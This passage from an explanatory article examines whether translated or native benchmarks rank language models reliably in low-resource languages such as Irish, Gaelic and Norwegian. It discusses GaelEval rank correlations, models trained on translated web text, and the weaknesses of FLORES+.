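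But a stronger result in the same table is that a test's subject mattered more than its origin. Two translated tests, of arithmetic and school science, matched the votes better than the native exams did. Wu and colleagues think that reasoning skills depend less on language and so survive translation better. This explanation fits poorly with the results of Tran and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 lost 18 points on mathematics and science questions when it worked in Irish. However, a loss that large need not change a model's rank if the other models lose about as much.

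Users' votes aren't a pure measure of language skill either. In the six languages that Wu and colleagues examined, writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of users' requests, followed mostly by common-sense reasoning and programming. Someone who votes for an answer because its program works may not care about the grammar. A test of Gaelic mutation could therefore be an excellent test of Gaelic even if it agrees poorly with users' votes.

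### Norwegian models trained on translations

Whether a test is translated or native matters most when the models being compared were themselves trained on different kinds of text, some translated and some native. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages to provide training text for languages that have too little. They then built small models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training text, which was either these translations or web text originally written in the language.

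On a broad suite made up largely of translated tests, the models trained on translations finished about 15% ahead of the models trained on native text, averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. They also needed 72% less training text to match the native models' final score.

Idahl and colleagues tested four Norwegian models, two trained on native text and two on translations, at 11 points during training. Both native-text models led throughout on completing Norwegian idioms and on quizzes from the national broadcaster NRK. Both translation-trained models led in the later stages of training on the Norwegian versions of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which were adapted by hand from English. Which training text looked better therefore depended on the kind of test. The native-text models were ahead on average over the whole NorEval suite.

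The native-text models lead on idioms because translated English web pages contain few Norwegian idioms. But the other models' advantage on the adapted tests may have little to do with translation. The English pages came from a collection filtered for quality, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that better source text alone could explain the gain. They also trained each model only once, and the models are far smaller than the chatbots people use. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how large it would be in a commercial model.

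The choice between translated and native tests could matter for Irish. The new collection contains 167 billion tokens of translated Irish, compared with 1.1 billion in the largest comparable collection of native web text. Training a model on both in those proportions would use about 150 times as much translated Irish as native Irish. If developers then checked the model only with translated tests, they would be using the kind of test on which training on translated text looked best in Norwegian.

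The same problem affects translation tasks. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-200, in four languages, including South Azerbaijani, a close relative of Turkish. Translation systems trained on good natural text did poorly on FLORES+ but improved greatly on a test with text from the relevant subject area, so FLORES+ alone would have suggested that the natural text was of little use. They also found that a program could get a noticeable BLEU score by copying only the names from the source sentence.

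### Three rankings of the same models for Gaelic

GaelEval makes it possible to compare rankings in a low-resource language with rich inflection, because Devine and colleagues gave the same 19 models a grammar test, a cultural quiz and a translation task. The correlation of 0.80 between the grammar test and the quiz comes from Spearman's formula, which works for the translation scores too:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

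Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests. Models with equal scores share the average of their ranks. With 19 models, n(n² − 1) is 6,840. These are some of the ranks, using Gaelic instructions for the grammar test, the Gaelic version of the quiz, and chrF for translation into Gaelic:

| Model | Grammar | Culture | Translation into Gaelic |
|---|---|---|---|
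| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5 | 18 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16 | 10 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 19 | 15 | 13 |

Across all 19 models, the rank correlation is 0.80 both between grammar and culture and between grammar and translation. The correlation between grammar and translation falls to 0.75 without GLM 4.7 and GPT OSS 20B, the two models with formatting failures.

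Much of the 0.80 correlation comes from the five models that lead both the grammar test and the quiz. Among the other 14, the correlation with grammar is only 0.51 for the quiz and 0.68 for translation. Gemini 3 scores far above GPT-4.1 Nano on all of these tests, but the ranking of models of middling ability varies much more from test to test.

Chance explains part of the disagreement. The models ranked sixth to twelfth in grammar answered between 51 and 60 of the 120 questions correctly. GPT-4.1 got 51 right with both Gaelic and English instructions, but it ranked 12th with the Gaelic ones and joint eighth with the English ones because other models' scores changed. Still, the two grammar rankings have a correlation of 0.95, well above the 0.80 between different tests. The 0.95 is a somewhat generous basis for comparison because both rankings use the same 120 questions.

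Luck also cannot easily explain GPT-4.1's fourth place in translation. It got 51 grammar questions right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came fourth in grammar, got 74. GPT-5 got 83 right, but GPT-4.1 had the higher chrF score for translation, 74.6 compared with 70.3. Someone choosing between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to correct learners' Gaelic would therefore pick the wrong one if they relied on the translation scores.

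These results don't directly test the critics' claim about English-derived benchmarks. The podcast transcripts in the translation task and the quiz are Gaelic in origin, so their agreement with the grammar test isn't evidence that FLORES-200 or BritEval, whose texts were first written in English, are sound. Devine and colleagues criticise both but report no scores on either. Running the same 19 models on BritEval would show whether it ranks them in the same order as the grammar test and whether it separates the middling models.

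### Finding faults

Developers can't learn what to fix from a ranking, even a perfect one. They couldn't tell from GPT-4.1's translation score that the model chose the wrong form in 69 of 120 grammar questions, or which rules it broke.

Idahl and colleagues found the same limit. Speakers of seven languages had rated translations from the Tower+ system well above those from OPUS-MT, an older and smaller system. Yet three Swedish models, two trained on Tower+ translations and one on OPUS-MT translations, did about equally well on the mostly multiple-choice suite. The difference appeared only in writing, when a model judge compared continuations of 100 sentence openings in each of five languages and ranked the models in the same order as the systems that had translated their training text.

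The judge found the translation-trained models at least as fluent as a model trained on native text, but human raters in a blind comparison more often preferred the native-text model in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. They more often preferred the translation-trained model only in Norwegian Bokmål. The samples were small, from 20 judgements for Spanish to 243 for Swedish, and Idahl and colleagues call the result preliminary. In Swedish, however, the translation-trained models had scored well above the native-text model on the multiple-choice suite, the reverse of the raters' preference.
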